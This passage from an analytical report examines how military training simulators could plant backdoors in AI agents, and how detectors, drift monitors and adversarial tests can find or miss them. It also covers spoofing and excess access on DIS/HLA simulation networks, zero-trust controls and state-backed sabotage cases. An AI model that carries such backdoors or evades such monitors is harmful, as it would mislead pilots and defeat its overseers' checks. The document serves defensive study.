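An engineer who watched the simulator closely might see odd objects and commands that had no effect, but engineers deliberately build both into ordinary simulators. In *domain randomisation*, they vary the lighting, add noise to the sensors and disturb the agent's actions during practice, so that the agent doesn't learn to rely on details that the simulator gets wrong. The real depth cameras in the robot trials sometimes returned blank patches around bright objects, so blank patches in the simulated picture would look like a deliberate attempt at realism.

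A supplier could present Daze's trigger as another random object and its random commands as another disturbance. Engineers also often run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, far more than anyone can watch, which would help hide the attack.

Statistics could still reveal the tampering, because disturbances in an untampered simulator don't depend on what the agent has just chosen. Suppose a simulator normally overrides 2% of commands at random. In a tampered one, no command given while the formation is visible would take effect. A left turn would have no further consequences, but any other command would set off a run of random commands. An engineer who suspected that formation could confirm it quickly from a log of commands and movements. An engineer who didn't know what to look for would have to search every combination of scene and command, and some would look suspicious by chance.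 Rathbun and colleagues suggest looking for such correlations but expect false alarms to be a problem.

Users could make the search easier by writing the randomisation themselves and asking the supplier for a simulator without any. Every overridden command would then need an explanation. This would take extra engineering work, and some suppliers may have built randomisation in too deeply to remove it.

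### Inspecting the simulator

As an immediate precaution, Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, because users can read the code. They add that this precaution can fail. A military flight simulator is a very large program, and a few malicious lines might sit among hundreds that disturb commands for legitimate reasons. A contractor may also refuse to hand over its code, in which case the squadron could make inspection a condition of the purchase.

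Reading the code doesn't work if the simulator is a neural network. Such a simulator, called a world model, learns from recordings to predict what will happen next, and an agent can train on its predictions. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a world model with a backdoor can look accurate on average and still fail in the states that matter most for safety. It might, for example, fail to predict a collision. If engineers use its output to train or test other agents, the fault spreads to them. *TrojanWorld* (2026) planted backdoors in three world-model systems, and none of the removal methods tested fully eliminated the attack without harming normal performance.

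Engineers could test for hidden behaviour without reading the simulators' code by comparing two simulators from different suppliers. At every step, they would start both from the same state, give both the same command and check that the aircraft moves in the same way. They would reset the state each time because even simulators that haven't been tampered with disagree slightly, and small differences grow quickly in a dogfight. Daze breaks the link between command and movement, so it should cause a mismatch. If the trigger appears in 0.3% of steps, a test of 1,000 steps has a 95% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of including it at least once.

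Recordings of real flights could replace the second simulator. Engineers would feed a pilot's recorded control movements into the simulator and check whether the simulated aircraft followed the recorded path. This test uses data an air force already has, but it covers only what pilots have flown.

Both comparisons could miss tampering that starts only during model training, so engineers would have to test the simulator at the settings and speed used in training. These proposals follow from how Daze works, and Rathbun and colleagues did not test them or any other defence.

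Testing the finished agent in a second simulator is much less useful because, as the second theorem predicts, the agent should play well there unless the test happens to contain the trigger.

### Inspecting the agent

Detectors that examine finished agents did well in the US intelligence programme. In its October 2024 round, they were tested on distinguishing clean versions of the simulated vehicle from those with a backdoor. The eight detectors that qualified for the analysis averaged 0.950 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one clean agent and one with a backdoor, a typical detector would rate the backdoored agent as more suspicious 95% of the time.

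The squadron can't count on the same result. That average covers only detectors that had met a minimum standard, and the agents were small. The detectors were also less accurate on more capable agents. They classified 93.9% of vehicles correctly when the vehicle's success rate in one of the test settings was below 98.5%, and 84.5% when it was higher. The programme's teams could often study collections of agents already known to be clean or poisoned, but the squadron would need a trusted simulator to produce its own.

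Yu and colleagues watch the agent while it is in use. Their software compares the probability the agent gives to each action with the average in clean runs:

**drift = ½ × the sum, over all actions, of ((probability now − clean average) / clean standard deviation)²**

If an opponent normally gives a left turn a probability of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and now gives it 0.16, that action adds ½ × (0.06 / 0.02)² = 4.5 to the drift. The software combines the drift over a whole run with a measure of how many steps look unusual. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the level that 95% of clean runs stay below, so about one clean run in twenty triggers a false alarm.

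In the attacks Yu and colleagues studied, backdoors caused some drift even without the trigger. They argue that this is inevitable because one network has to learn two conflicting tasks, but that is doubtful. In Rathbun and colleagues' theory, an agent can keep the best honest policy unchanged and add only the response to the trigger, so a well-trained agent might show no drift until the trigger appeared.

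The method also needs clean runs, which an owner with only a tampered simulator cannot produce. When drift persists, the software can replace the agent's action with the most common action at the same point in past clean runs. That may work for a repetitive task, but it suits a dogfight poorly because two fights are rarely alike after 30 seconds.

If inspection finds a backdoor, the squadron should restart training in a simulator it trusts, because Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

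### Attacking the agent before someone else does

A squadron can also look for weaknesses by trying to make its own agent fail. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic way to do this for software that advises people on decisions. The researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government.

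Tests of the framework used a game called CyberStrike, in which an agent directs four hackers against a network of eight computers. Some computers defend others, and a hacker who attacks a defended one is lost for the rest of the game. The agent sees the game as 100 numbers. The framework changes one of these numbers at one moment. If that alters the agent's action, the framework plays out the rest of the game and compares the result with that of the original game. The change doesn't affect the real state of the game, so the test measures the harm done by a single false reading.

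For one agent, the most harmful false reading was about whether computer 3 was defending computer 2. An agent that didn't know about the defence might attack computer 2 too early and lose a hacker. The false reading did the most damage at steps 10 and 15 but tended to help the agent in the first two steps, so a tester who tried false readings only at the start of a game would have concluded that this one was harmless.

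Bissey and colleagues also tested whether false readings designed for one agent would work on another, using five agents trained with two algorithms, A2C and DQN. The two DQN agents took the tester's chosen action 45.8% and 2.3% of the time when given readings designed for them, but never when given readings designed for other agents. The A2C agents were about as vulnerable to readings designed for other agents as to those designed for them. Keeping an agent secret may therefore protect it or may not, depending partly on how it was trained.

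The framework gives a squadron a ranked list of the sensor readings that most need protection or a backup. It is less suited to finding backdoors, because it changes one number at a time and a trigger can be a pattern of several, such as the cross of five squares used as one trigger in the lava experiments. With 100 numbers, there are 100 single changes to try but more than 75 million ways to choose five. The test also relies on a simulator to play out each game, so a tampered simulator could distort the results. Bissey and colleagues left defences to future research.

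A more promising way to find a trigger is to have another AI search for it. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) did this for agents that compete against each other, by training an opponent to find moves that make the agent fail badly. Most of the moves it found against backdoored agents resembled the real trigger, and it found none that made clean agents fail this way. For the squadron, this would mean rewarding a second AI pilot for making the first one fail badly. The second pilot could find a trigger that is a formation or a manoeuvre, but not one that no aircraft can produce, such as a mark on the ground.

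### Whether the same attack would work on a pilot

All of these experiments were on software. They show that a simulator can plant a backdoor in an agent, and the robot trials show that the backdoor can carry over to real machines. Agents trained in simulation have already flown a real aircraft, the Gripen E. A backdoor in an AI wingman could directly endanger the pilot flying beside it, even if that pilot had been taught nothing false.

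It is reasonable to infer that a pilot who trains against a compromised opponent could learn false tactics, because agents can carry backdoors and the Typhoon trial showed that students adopt habits that work only in the simulator. But none of these studies put a person against an agent with a backdoor, so it is unknown how many fights it would take to teach a false tactic, or how many pilots would become suspicious first.

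Daze would be much less likely to work directly on a pilot in a simulator cockpit. If a pilot made one decision a second and the trigger appeared in 1% of them, it would appear 36 times an hour. Each time the pilot did anything but the attacker's chosen action, the controls would stop responding properly, and the pilot would report a fault during the first session. The MuJoCo agents practised for 2 million steps, which would take a pilot about 556 hours at one decision a second. A pilot could also recognise the strange behaviour of the controls from experience of other aircraft, which an agent doesn't have.

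A subtler version might escape notice, for example one that made the pilot's missiles slightly less accurate after any response except the chosen one. If Chapman and Valle are right that small changes can gradually distort an expert's judgement, this would have some effect, but they had no measurements to support their idea.

Human pilots could notice tampering that AI agents miss. A squadron could ask a few experienced pilots to fly the same version of the simulator that its agents use, with the same settings, and report anything odd. A few hours of flying would take much less work than reading the code, but it would not reveal tampering that the supplier had designed to switch off whenever a person was at the controls.

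## False messages and excess access in networked exercises

In a networked exercise, a simulator that nobody has tampered with can still show its pilot a false battle, because it draws many of the aircraft from messages that arrive over the network. If a squadron flies against an allied squadron at another base, for example, each simulator draws the opposing jets this way. Most such exchanges use DIS or HLA, standards that grew out of work in the 1980s and 1990s. Their designers left most of the security to the network.

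### What a DIS message contains

The basic DIS message describes one unit. It starts with an identifier made up of three numbers, for the site, the program and the unit, then gives the unit's side, vehicle type, position, velocity and orientation. Other messages report that a unit has fired or that a weapon has exploded at a certain place, and the simulator running the target works out the damage.

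Simulators don't send a new position for every frame of the picture. Receivers fill the gaps by dead reckoning, which in its simplest form assumes a constant velocity:

**estimated position = last reported position + reported velocity × time since the report**

If a message puts a jet 20 kilometres away and approaching at 250 metres per second, the other simulators will draw it at 19.5 kilometres two seconds later. The jet's own simulator does the same calculation and sends a new message when the estimate has drifted too far from the jet's true position. It also sends one every few seconds even if nothing has changed, so that simulators that join late can also draw the jet.

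The identifier names the sender of a message but doesn't prove who sent it. *In Through the Out Door* (Skinner, 2021), a paper by a manager at the simulator maker Thales, warns that DIS and HLA both rely on the network being secure and do very little to establish who is taking part. An intruder on the network could therefore send messages describing an aircraft that doesn't exist, and the other simulators would display it.

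Sending false positions for an aircraft that someone is flying would be harder to hide than inventing one, because the aircraft's own simulator would keep sending the true position and the aircraft would jump back and forth on the screen. A false explosion could destroy a jet whose pilot had done everything right, and the scoring program would record the loss like any other. One such loss might only puzzle the instructor, but repeated losses after the same manoeuvre could teach pilots to avoid it even though it works.

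An intruder can collect information without sending anything, because simulators normally broadcast DIS messages to the whole exercise. Skinner notes that software for reading them is easy to get. Even positions alone can be sensitive. A jet that flies at 250 metres per second and turns 15 degrees (0.262 radians) each second has a sideways acceleration of 250 × 0.262, or about 65 metres per second squared, which is 6.7 times gravity. Someone who recorded enough turns at different heights and speeds could work out how tightly the simulated jet can turn. A more faithful simulator would reveal more about the real jet.

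### Publishing and subscribing in HLA

The shared software that passes data between HLA federates is the runtime infrastructure. Elkins, Wilson and Gracanin (2001), in *Security Issues in High Level Architecture Based Distributed Simulation*, set out the normal order of events, which in outline is:

1. One federate creates the federation and the others join it.
2. Each federate *publishes* the classes of data it will supply, such as aircraft positions.
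3. Each federate *subscribes* to the classes it wants to receive.
4. The runtime infrastructure alerts the suppliers that somebody wants their data.
5. The suppliers send updates, and the runtime infrastructure forwards them to the subscribers.

A shared data model lists every class in the exercise. Each federate also has a simulation object model, which lists the classes that federate exchanges.

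Skinner considers HLA slightly more secure than DIS. But HLA's subscriptions are meant to avoid sending unwanted data, and a federate doesn't need anyone's permission to subscribe. Before the newest version, HLA had no standard way even to control which federates could join, according to Möller, Karlsson and colleagues (2021), in *Security in Simulation*. To connect Prepar3D, a commercial flight simulator, a user enters the federation's name, a network address, a name for the federate and some ID numbers, according to Prepar3D's *High Level Architecture Overview*. The other participants can see from these details what the newcomer calls itself.

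Stout, van den Berg and Morgese Zangrandi (2024), in *Zero Trust security in cloud-based simulation*, point out that a federate that has joined an exercise can subscribe to more data than it needs, or publish unnecessary data to provoke revealing responses from the others. It could also try to take control of another federate's data or send a management message that ejects a participant. An ejection would be obvious, but an excessive subscription doesn't disrupt the exercise, so nobody has much reason to look for one.

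### Early plans for security

The Institute for Simulation and Training's *Communication Architecture For Distributed Interactive Simulation (CADIS)* (1992), a draft explanation of the planned DIS communications standard, warned that messages would reveal weapon characteristics and tactics, and perhaps the plan for a real operation. It said eavesdroppers could include "users who are legitimately connected" but read data not meant for them. The draft also called for proof of participants' identities, protection against altered data, and tamper-proof logs.

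The draft then gave reasons to postpone some of the protection. Encryption equipment for the fastest networks, which carried 100 megabits per second, was still in development. The institute also expected each network to run only one simulation at a time for the moment, so organisers could physically keep everyone else out. The draft's section on security models contained only headings marked "to be added".

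Waiting was reasonable when computers were slow and a delayed message could spoil a simulated fight. It became harder to justify as organisers linked more sites and computers improved. Skinner (2025) estimates in *Stockholm Syndrome*, a paper on the age of these standards, that a typical PC's processor is now more than 6,000 times faster than in 1995.

Researchers proposed fixes for HLA soon after its introduction in 1996. Elkins and colleagues describe a 1998 design from ONERA/CERT, a French research centre, for companies that wanted to run a joint simulation without revealing trade secrets. The design gave every federate and every class of data a security label, and the runtime infrastructure discarded a request to publish or subscribe if the labels didn't match. It relied on a trusted third party to run the network, and each machine could host federates from only one company.

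Elkins and colleagues used IPSec, a standard that encrypts and authenticates traffic between computers outside the applications, because they wanted to change the runtime infrastructure as little as possible. In their main test, two Windows 2000 machines each ran four copies of a small sample federate. IPSec lengthened the runs by between 0.1% and 3.4% when the federates ran separately, and by between 7.3% and 9.7% when all eight ran together. The slowdown also grew as they made the federate larger, so the test doesn't show that a big exercise would slow down by less than 10%.

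IPSec would keep an outsider from reading the traffic, but it identifies computers, not the programs running on them. Elkins and colleagues acknowledged that it could not separate two federates of different classifications on one machine. IPSec also wouldn't stop an approved computer from subscribing to everything. Elkins and colleagues suggested adding certificates and access lists, so that an air traffic controller could see a fighter's position but not its weapons. They didn't build this, which would have required extensions to the runtime infrastructure.

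### Zero trust and the access token

Armed forces have usually protected exercises by putting everything on a closed network approved for the most highly classified item on it. The weaknesses of DIS and HLA then matter much less, provided nobody hostile gets in. For a few simulators in one locked building, this may still be the most sensible arrangement. Skinner's 2021 paper argues that a closed network becomes expensive and slow to change in larger exercises, and that a multinational exercise can use only data that its least-cleared participant is allowed to see. A corrupted program inside the network faces few further barriers.

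Zero-trust systems are designed on the assumption that an attacker is already inside the network, so being on the network does not by itself give a program any access. The program has to prove its identity, it gets access only to what its job requires, and the system keeps checking it afterwards.

Stout and colleagues, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, applied this to HLA. They treat authentication (proving who you are), authorisation (what you may do) and encryption as the minimum, because each is much weaker without the others. Their method uses an *identity provider*, a separate service that holds the credentials of every user and program. A federate joins in four steps:

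1. It opens encrypted connections.
2. It proves its identity to the identity provider and receives an *access token*, a digital pass.
3. It presents the token to the runtime infrastructure, which checks with the identity provider that the token is valid.
4. The runtime infrastructure completes the connection.

Many websites use the same technology, OpenID Connect, to sign people in. The runtime infrastructure doesn't need to store passwords, and the squadron could keep the identity provider on a separate, closely monitored network. The squadron would have to guard the provider well, because whoever controlled it could issue passes to anyone. If the provider failed just before an exercise, nobody new could join.

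The token carries five statements, called claims, about what its holder may do. The table shows them for an invented federate, a contractor's program that supplies weather to the squadron's exercise.

| Claim | Value for the weather federate |
|---|---|
| Federations it may join | This week's exercise |
| Names it may use | Weather 1 |
| Types of federate it may be | Weather service |
| Operations it may perform | Join a federation, but not create one |
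| Data it may send and receive | Send wind and cloud; receive aircraft positions |

The last claim corresponds to the federate's declaration. HLA already requires every federate to have one, and Stout and colleagues propose agreeing on these declarations in advance and using them as a limit.

### A request outside the declaration

Suppose an attacker has hidden code in an update to the weather program, so that it now also requests the radar settings of every aircraft. The program connects with a valid token and joins under its usual name. It subscribes to aircraft positions, which it needs to work out where detailed weather is required. A checking program, the authoriser, finds that class in the declaration and allows the request.

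The program then tries to subscribe to radar settings. The authoriser doesn't find them in the declaration, so the weather federate gets an error message and the runtime infrastructure doesn't add it to the list of subscribers. Without the check, the contractor's program would have received the radar settings for the rest of the exercise, while the weather looked normal.

The check works only if the declaration lists no more than the program needs. If the contractor had included radar settings in the weather program's declaration and nobody had objected, the request would have succeeded. Stout and colleagues want every member of the federation to be able to read every declaration, so an ally who owns the radar data could object. That review takes time and needs people who know what a weather program should require.

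The authoriser also checks the class of a message but not whether its contents are true. The weather federate's token doesn't allow it to publish aircraft, so it can't invent one, but it can still send false wind data. A federate that runs the enemy air force has permission to publish aircraft and could invent ten more. The method is therefore much better at preventing excess access than false messages, though it reduces the number of programs that could have sent a given false message. Stout and colleagues list deeper inspection of the data as future work.

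Some legitimate access will also reveal secrets. The allied squadron's simulators need the positions of the jets they are fighting, and the squadron can use those positions to calculate how well the jets turn. Withholding the positions would end the simulated fight, so keeping the jets' performance secret would require changing the data itself, for example with the filters used between networks of different classification.

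### The test at CWIX 2024

Stout and colleagues tried their controls at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), an annual NATO event where countries check whether their systems work together. A cloud platform in the Netherlands ran the federation and supplied services such as computer-generated forces. Three HLA federates connected to it: MASA's SWORD and IABG's KORA from Poland, and the US Army's OneSAF from Orlando. Other programs, including one called Mission Command Agent, used WebLVC, a protocol for connecting web applications to simulations.

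The three federates used the 2010 version of HLA, which has no standard authentication, so the team put a security proxy between them and the runtime infrastructure. The proxy checked each token with the identity provider and fetched approved declarations from a protected file store.

For each test case, a partner connected with a different token. One token allowed every class of data, another only certain classes, another none, and another only the classes in the program's own declaration. Other cases varied which federations a program could join and which names and types it could use.

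Most partners needed a day or less to adapt their software. An HLA federate had to supply a token when it connected and use a newer connection library. A WebLVC client also had to request its token. The short adaptation time is the test's most useful result, because a control that took each ally months to install would probably never be used in an exercise.

Programs also correctly received errors when they tried to publish or subscribe beyond their permissions, and they could join only the federations listed in their tokens. The controls stayed on throughout the event, including a mission rehearsal of several hours with all the clients. The team also used the identity provider to control people's access to the web application that managed the simulation. Without that, someone could have read restricted data on the application's map even though the connection behind it was secure.

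After a refusal, some programs carried on with the data they were allowed, while others shut down completely. A mistake in a token could therefore remove a whole simulator from an exercise, so organisers would need to rehearse with the real permissions. Some federates couldn't change the type they reported, so the team added more permitted types to their tokens. That was sensible for a test, but a long-running exercise could accumulate many such exceptions.

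### What the test left out

The test by Stout and colleagues supports the conclusion that the controls are easy to adopt and block the right requests when everyone cooperates. This is narrower than their own conclusion that the method lets cloud and on-site simulations connect safely and securely.

The biggest gap is encryption, which the team left out to make adoption easier. They explain elsewhere in the paper that an attacker on the same network could easily capture an unencrypted credential and reuse it. The tokens at CWIX travelled over unencrypted connections, so anyone who copied one could probably have joined with its rightful owner's permissions.

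The HLA federates also received their tokens in advance instead of requesting them from the identity provider. Unlike the WebLVC clients, they therefore skipped the step of proving their identity. Tokens issued in advance may have to stay valid for longer, which would make a stolen one more useful.

Stout and colleagues ran no specific tests of performance or stability. They had the impression that federates took longer to start up but then ran more or less normally, and they attributed the slower start mostly to the new connection protocol, distance and network layout. They may be right, but without measurements nobody can say how much delay the checks would add to a fast air battle.

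The paper reports no trial against a skilled attacker. The refusals it describes occurred when cooperative partners used tokens that the organisers had deliberately restricted. It reports no attempt to forge a token, bypass the proxy or break into the identity provider, all of which a specialist team could try at a later exercise.

Skinner adds in a 2025 paper that the method doesn't solve how to revoke an identity while the system is running. If the squadron discovers halfway through an exercise that the contractor's weather program is corrupt, cancelling the program's token will stop it from rejoining but may not end its existing connection. Skinner sells simulators and argues for a more radical redesign built around shared data, so he has a reason to stress the weaknesses of the existing standards. He is also vice-chair of the NATO group that oversees work on military simulation, including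 the task group behind this test. His criticism seems fair, because zero trust is supposed to involve continual checking.

Organisers could partly compensate by recording what each federate requests and sends. Stout and colleagues recommend monitoring and logs because active controls can make mistakes, but they haven't tested how well logging would work. The 1992 draft already identified the main difficulty, storing and analysing an enormous amount of data, and suggested recording only selected events. For the squadron, the most valuable events would probably be refused requests, new subscriptions and the first appearance of each unit. If staff later found a false aircraft in the recording, they could trace which federate introduced it and identify which pilots needed to repeat the session.

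### What HLA 4 adds

The newest version of the standard, HLA 4, makes some of this easier. It lets the runtime infrastructure control which federates may connect and which may create or join a federation. *Security in HLA 4*, by the HLA software supplier Pitch Technologies, explains that a plug-in handles these permissions, so an organisation can use its existing sign-in system. The options include digital keys and certificates. But two allies may choose different systems, so Stout and colleagues want the standard to specify OpenID Connect and a common set of claims.

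HLA 4 also introduces the Federate Protocol, which standardizes how a federate communicates with the runtime infrastructure over a network. Suppliers previously used their own methods. Pitch Technologies' *HLA 4 in the Cloud* adds that a federate can drop its connection and resume without restarting, and that TLS 1.3, which also protects websites, can encrypt all the traffic.

HLA 4 makes that encryption optional, so a federation can comply with the standard and still send its data, and its passwords or tokens, in a form that anyone on the network can read. Stout and colleagues strongly recommend making encryption a requirement. One reason to leave it optional is that a closed network may already have its own encryption equipment, and a second layer would slow the network somewhat. But an optional feature can easily stay switched off, so the squadron should require encryption in the contract.

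Stout and colleagues, who examined HLA 4 shortly before its approval, found that its authoriser controls which federates join but doesn't stop a federate that has joined from sending or receiving classes it didn't declare. Pitch's statement that HLA 4 ensures only federates with the right permissions can access and modify simulation data is therefore too generous if it means permission for each class of data. In the weather example, HLA 4 alone would have admitted the program and then let it subscribe to the radar settings. The team's proposed extension would prevent this by comparing each request with the federate's declaration.

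Skinner suggested in 2021 that zero trust might be easier to add to HLA than to DIS. This seems likely because HLA's runtime infrastructure can reject a request for all participants. In a DIS exercise, every receiver would have to check messages for itself, or the organisers would have to put checkpoints on the network. Version 8 of DIS was going through approval in 2025.

### Adoption since 2025

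SISO, the professional body responsible for both standards, announced in March 2025 that IEEE, the engineering association that publishes them, had approved the new version, HLA 4 (SISO's *HLA 4 Approved by IEEE* (2025)). IEEE (2025) published the framework and rules on 14 May. It published the interface specification, which programmers need to build compatible software, on 21 August.

Commercial software appeared quickly. Pitch released a runtime infrastructure with official support for HLA 4 in June 2025, according to Halldale's *Major Upgrade Released for Simulation Connectivity Tool* (2025). Pitch Technologies' *Introducing Pitch pRTI 6* lists federate authorisation as a feature. A competing product from MAK includes a server for the Federate Protocol. Armed forces can therefore buy the new features, but these releases do not show how many exercises use them.

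Existing simulators will take longer to change. NATO's *Modelling and Simulation Architecture Standards for Technical Interoperability* (2023), the alliance's agreement on using HLA, is still listed as current, though it predates HLA 4 by two years. At CWIX 2025, TNO researchers tested whether simulators could exchange descriptions of simulated cyber events, and Dingemanse reports no major shortcomings. Such exchanges would help in training people to deal with cyberattacks, but the researchers did not test the access controls again.

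American forces have a stronger reason to hurry. Since 2022, the US government has required federal systems to encrypt data in storage and in transit and to follow zero trust principles (Skinner, 2025), and the next deadline is in 2027. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) covers a reported data breach of Cloud One, the service's main cloud platform, and cites experts who say zero trust keeps changing and is never finished. In the squadron's exercise, that would mean reviewing the weather program's declaration after every update and cancelling its token when the contract ends.

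## Who might attack training systems, and what evidence there is

Experiments show that someone with the right access could poison a tutor's data or plant a backdoor through a simulator. Whether anyone would go to the trouble is a separate question. The argument that training systems are a likely target rests on four claims:

1. States want to corrupt their rivals' military AI.
2. Training systems are easier to reach than weapons.
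3. The damage would last and go unnoticed.
4. An attacker would gain more by corrupting a training system than by spying on it.

The argument holds only if all four assumptions are true. For example, if spying were more useful to an attacker than sabotage, an intruder who got into a simulator would copy its data and leave the lessons unchanged.

### Whether states want to corrupt each other's military AI

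The most explicit public case for poisoning rivals' training data comes from Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer who was on a graduate course when he wrote it. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), his post on the Lieber Institute's blog about the law of war, proposes that the United States secretly poison the data behind rivals' military AI in peacetime, so that an enemy drone might fail to recognise American vehicles. Conti would have this done under Title 50, the part of US law that covers covert action, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He argues that poisoning is cheap to carry out and expensive for the victim to find and repair.

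He also gives reasons for caution. China and Russia are working on countermeasures, such as validating their datasets and monitoring how their models behave. They could retaliate, and American forces rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States.

The post is a proposal, and Conti states that the views are his own. He offers no evidence that the United States has done any of this. Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* nevertheless reported that the military "is now deploying" the tactic, while repeating Conti's examples. More careful work also draws on the proposal. Hershkovitz, who wrote a long memorandum on poisoning for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, states in *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) that government hackers use poisoning to degrade confidence in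 AI-assisted intelligence, and cites Conti among several sources. The three publications are therefore not independent evidence, because they all rely at least partly on one officer's suggestion.

Other writers give the motive some support. In an article for the US National Defense University's press, Grossman (2026) defines "analytic superiority" to include degrading an adversary's ability to build and use analytic models. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) describe how much armed forces now depend on such models. The US military uses its Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI that advises commanders. The more a commander relies on these systems, the more an enemy could gain by corrupting their data.

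American officials were already worried about poisoned data in 2024. Jennifer Swanson, then in charge of Army software policy, told a conference, "I don't think our data is poisoned now", but also asked how anyone would know, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*.

But Swanson worried most about algorithms that inform battlefield decisions, and Conti's examples are reconnaissance, targeting and logistics. A state that could poison a rival's AI would probably start with systems like these, because hiding a tank from a drone helps immediately, while teaching a pilot a bad habit might never help. These writings are reasonable evidence that states are interested in corrupting military AI, but only weak evidence that this interest extends to AI tutors.

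### A simulator that a state probably did corrupt

The evidence about simulators is better, though it concerns software from 2005 with no AI. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) is the first public analysis of malware that altered the results of engineering programs. Symantec's *Fast16* then identified two of the programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions, and concluded that the attackers targeted simulations of nuclear detonations.

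The malware altered results only in full simulations of an explosion, so an engineer who tested an infected copy on a simulated car crash would have found nothing wrong. Its main mechanisms activated only when the simulated material was denser than uranium ever gets outside an imploding bomb. They then reduced the reported pressure gradually, so the graph had no sudden drop.

It also copied itself to other computers on the same network. SentinelOne's researchers point out that repeating a calculation on a separate system would normally expose this kind of sabotage, but the copying made the second computer more likely to give the same wrong answer. The same problem would arise if the squadron compared its simulator with another that the intruder could also reach.

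According to Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), a state almost certainly created the program, probably the United States, and the target was Iran. One clue is a list that hackers leaked in 2017, with instructions for US National Security Agency operators who found other spies' tools on a computer they had entered. The entry for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests the agency knew what fast16 was, but not necessarily that Americans wrote it.

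At least one capable attacker has altered simulation software that its users trusted so that it gave false results in selected cases, which is what an attacker would do to the squadron's missile. But few simulators matter to a rival as much as those of a nuclear weapons programme. The attackers adapted their code to as many as ten versions of the software, apparently over several years. A refuelling trainer would hardly justify that effort, though a simulator used by every fighter pilot in a large air force might.

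### Whether training systems are easier to reach than weapons

Training systems have many outside suppliers and users, and intruders have exploited this. In late 2012, young video-game hackers spent two months inside a US Army computer system, according to Nextgov's *Army Network Hacked By Gamers Seeking Apache Helicopter Simulator* (2014). They got in through Zombie Studios, a game developer that was making a simulator for Apache helicopter pilots. Prosecutors alleged that they took the simulator software, unreleased games and plans for the Xbox One console. Two of the four defendants had pleaded guilty to conspiracy by the time the charges became public (U.S. Department of Justice, *Four Members of International Computer Hacking Ring Indicted for Stealing Gaming Technology*, 2014).

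A more determined group attacked a South Korean company that works on military war games. Asia News Network (2023) reports the police account. The malicious emails began in April 2022, and in January 2023 the hackers took over an administrative employee's account and installed malware. They could then watch the company's work in real time, and they stole the personal details of all its employees. The next month they sent emails disguised as tax certificates to employees posted to the joint US–South Korean simulation centre. The American military network blocked the malware, but some employees forwarded the emails to outside accounts and infected their own computers.

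The police blamed Kimsuky, a North Korean group, partly because the internet addresses matched those used in a 2014 attack on South Korea's nuclear power operator. North Korea has previously denied involvement in cyber espionage (DW, *North Korea hackers target US-South Korea drills*, 2023).

Military colleges are exposed too. In March 2021, contractors noticed intruders on the network of the UK Defence Academy, which teaches 28,000 people a year and had moved more of its courses online during the pandemic. According to Forces News' *'Damage' caused in cyber attack on UK Defence Academy*, Air Marshal Edward Stringer, a senior official at the time who has since retired, did not know whether criminals or a state were responsible, but said the intruders might have been looking for a back door into other defence systems.

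In all these cases, however, the systems that were easy to reach held relatively little of military value. The Defence Academy kept no sensitive information on its network, and the intruders did not get beyond it. The South Korean police said that no military information was stolen. An air combat simulator that uses secret performance figures would normally sit on a closed network, as a weapon's design data does, and none of these intruders is known to have entered such a network.

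Closed networks still need software from outside. If an intruder at a supplier had altered the next update for the squadron's simulator, its technicians would have installed it on the closed network. The claim that training systems are easier to reach is therefore well supported for suppliers and unclassified learning platforms, but plausible and unproven for the most sensitive simulators.

### Whether the damage would last and go unnoticed

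The fast16 case shows how long sabotage can escape public attention. Someone uploaded its main program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, nearly a decade before SentinelOne explained it. By 2026, only one of those products flagged the file, and with limited confidence.

Even ordinary intrusions can be discovered by chance, and a single wrong number in a simulator would leave fewer traces than an intruder who copies files. Staff discovered the breach of the US Air Force's Cloud One platform during upgrade work, according to iTnews' *Hackers breach US Air Force's flagship computing platform* (2026). Stone and Satter warned that the breach could put tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026). It did not affect classified or mission-critical systems, according to SecurityWeek's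 *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026).

Hershkovitz adds that an attacker can place poison years before it is needed and leave it dormant until a crisis.

The victims may still have noticed something wrong, even without any publicity. Symantec's researchers found that the attackers had added support for an older version of the simulation software after a newer one. They suggest that users saw odd results and went back to the older version, so the attackers began targeting that version too. An expert may also spot a changed output because it disagrees with others that depend on it.

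Ordinary training can correct errors. The Typhoon trial exposed a bad habit on the first flight that could reveal it. Errors may also disappear when tactics change, when instructors rewrite courses, or when a model is retrained without its old data. The damage is most likely to last where peacetime flying cannot correct the error, as with the missile's range.

### Whether corruption gains more than spying

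This is the weakest of the four claims. A spy who copies the squadron's missile data learns that the real range is 30 kilometres and can tell pilots on their own side how far away to stay. A saboteur who changes the figure to 36 kilometres gains only if war breaks out while the squadron's pilots still believe it. The saboteur also risks discovery, which could end years of useful access.

As an invented example, suppose a planner sees a 5% chance of such a war and a 50% chance that tampering would end the spies' access. To break even, the sabotage would have to be worth ten times as much in a war as the access is worth altogether, since 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Sabotage would be easier to justify if the planner expected war next year, or if the spies had already copied everything useful.

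Simulators may also be becoming more attractive to spies. McArdle (2017), in *Gaming To Victory*, urged armed forces to practise for cyberattacks in simulators, partly because practising on real weapons could reveal their weaknesses to an observer. A spy could learn the same weaknesses by stealing a simulator that reproduces them accurately. McArdle also expected most network attacks in combat to be jamming and other attempts to cut forces off, which are simpler than falsifying data.

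The best reason for an attacker to corrupt a training system is that doing so can benefit them even after the victim finds out. Conti reasons that a force that stops trusting its targeting algorithms may go back to slower human methods. An air force that found a false missile range in one simulator would have to check the others and retrain its pilots, and might not trust its scores for years. However, an attacker could get some of this effect at much less risk by spreading a convincing rumour.

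### How many incidents changed what people learned

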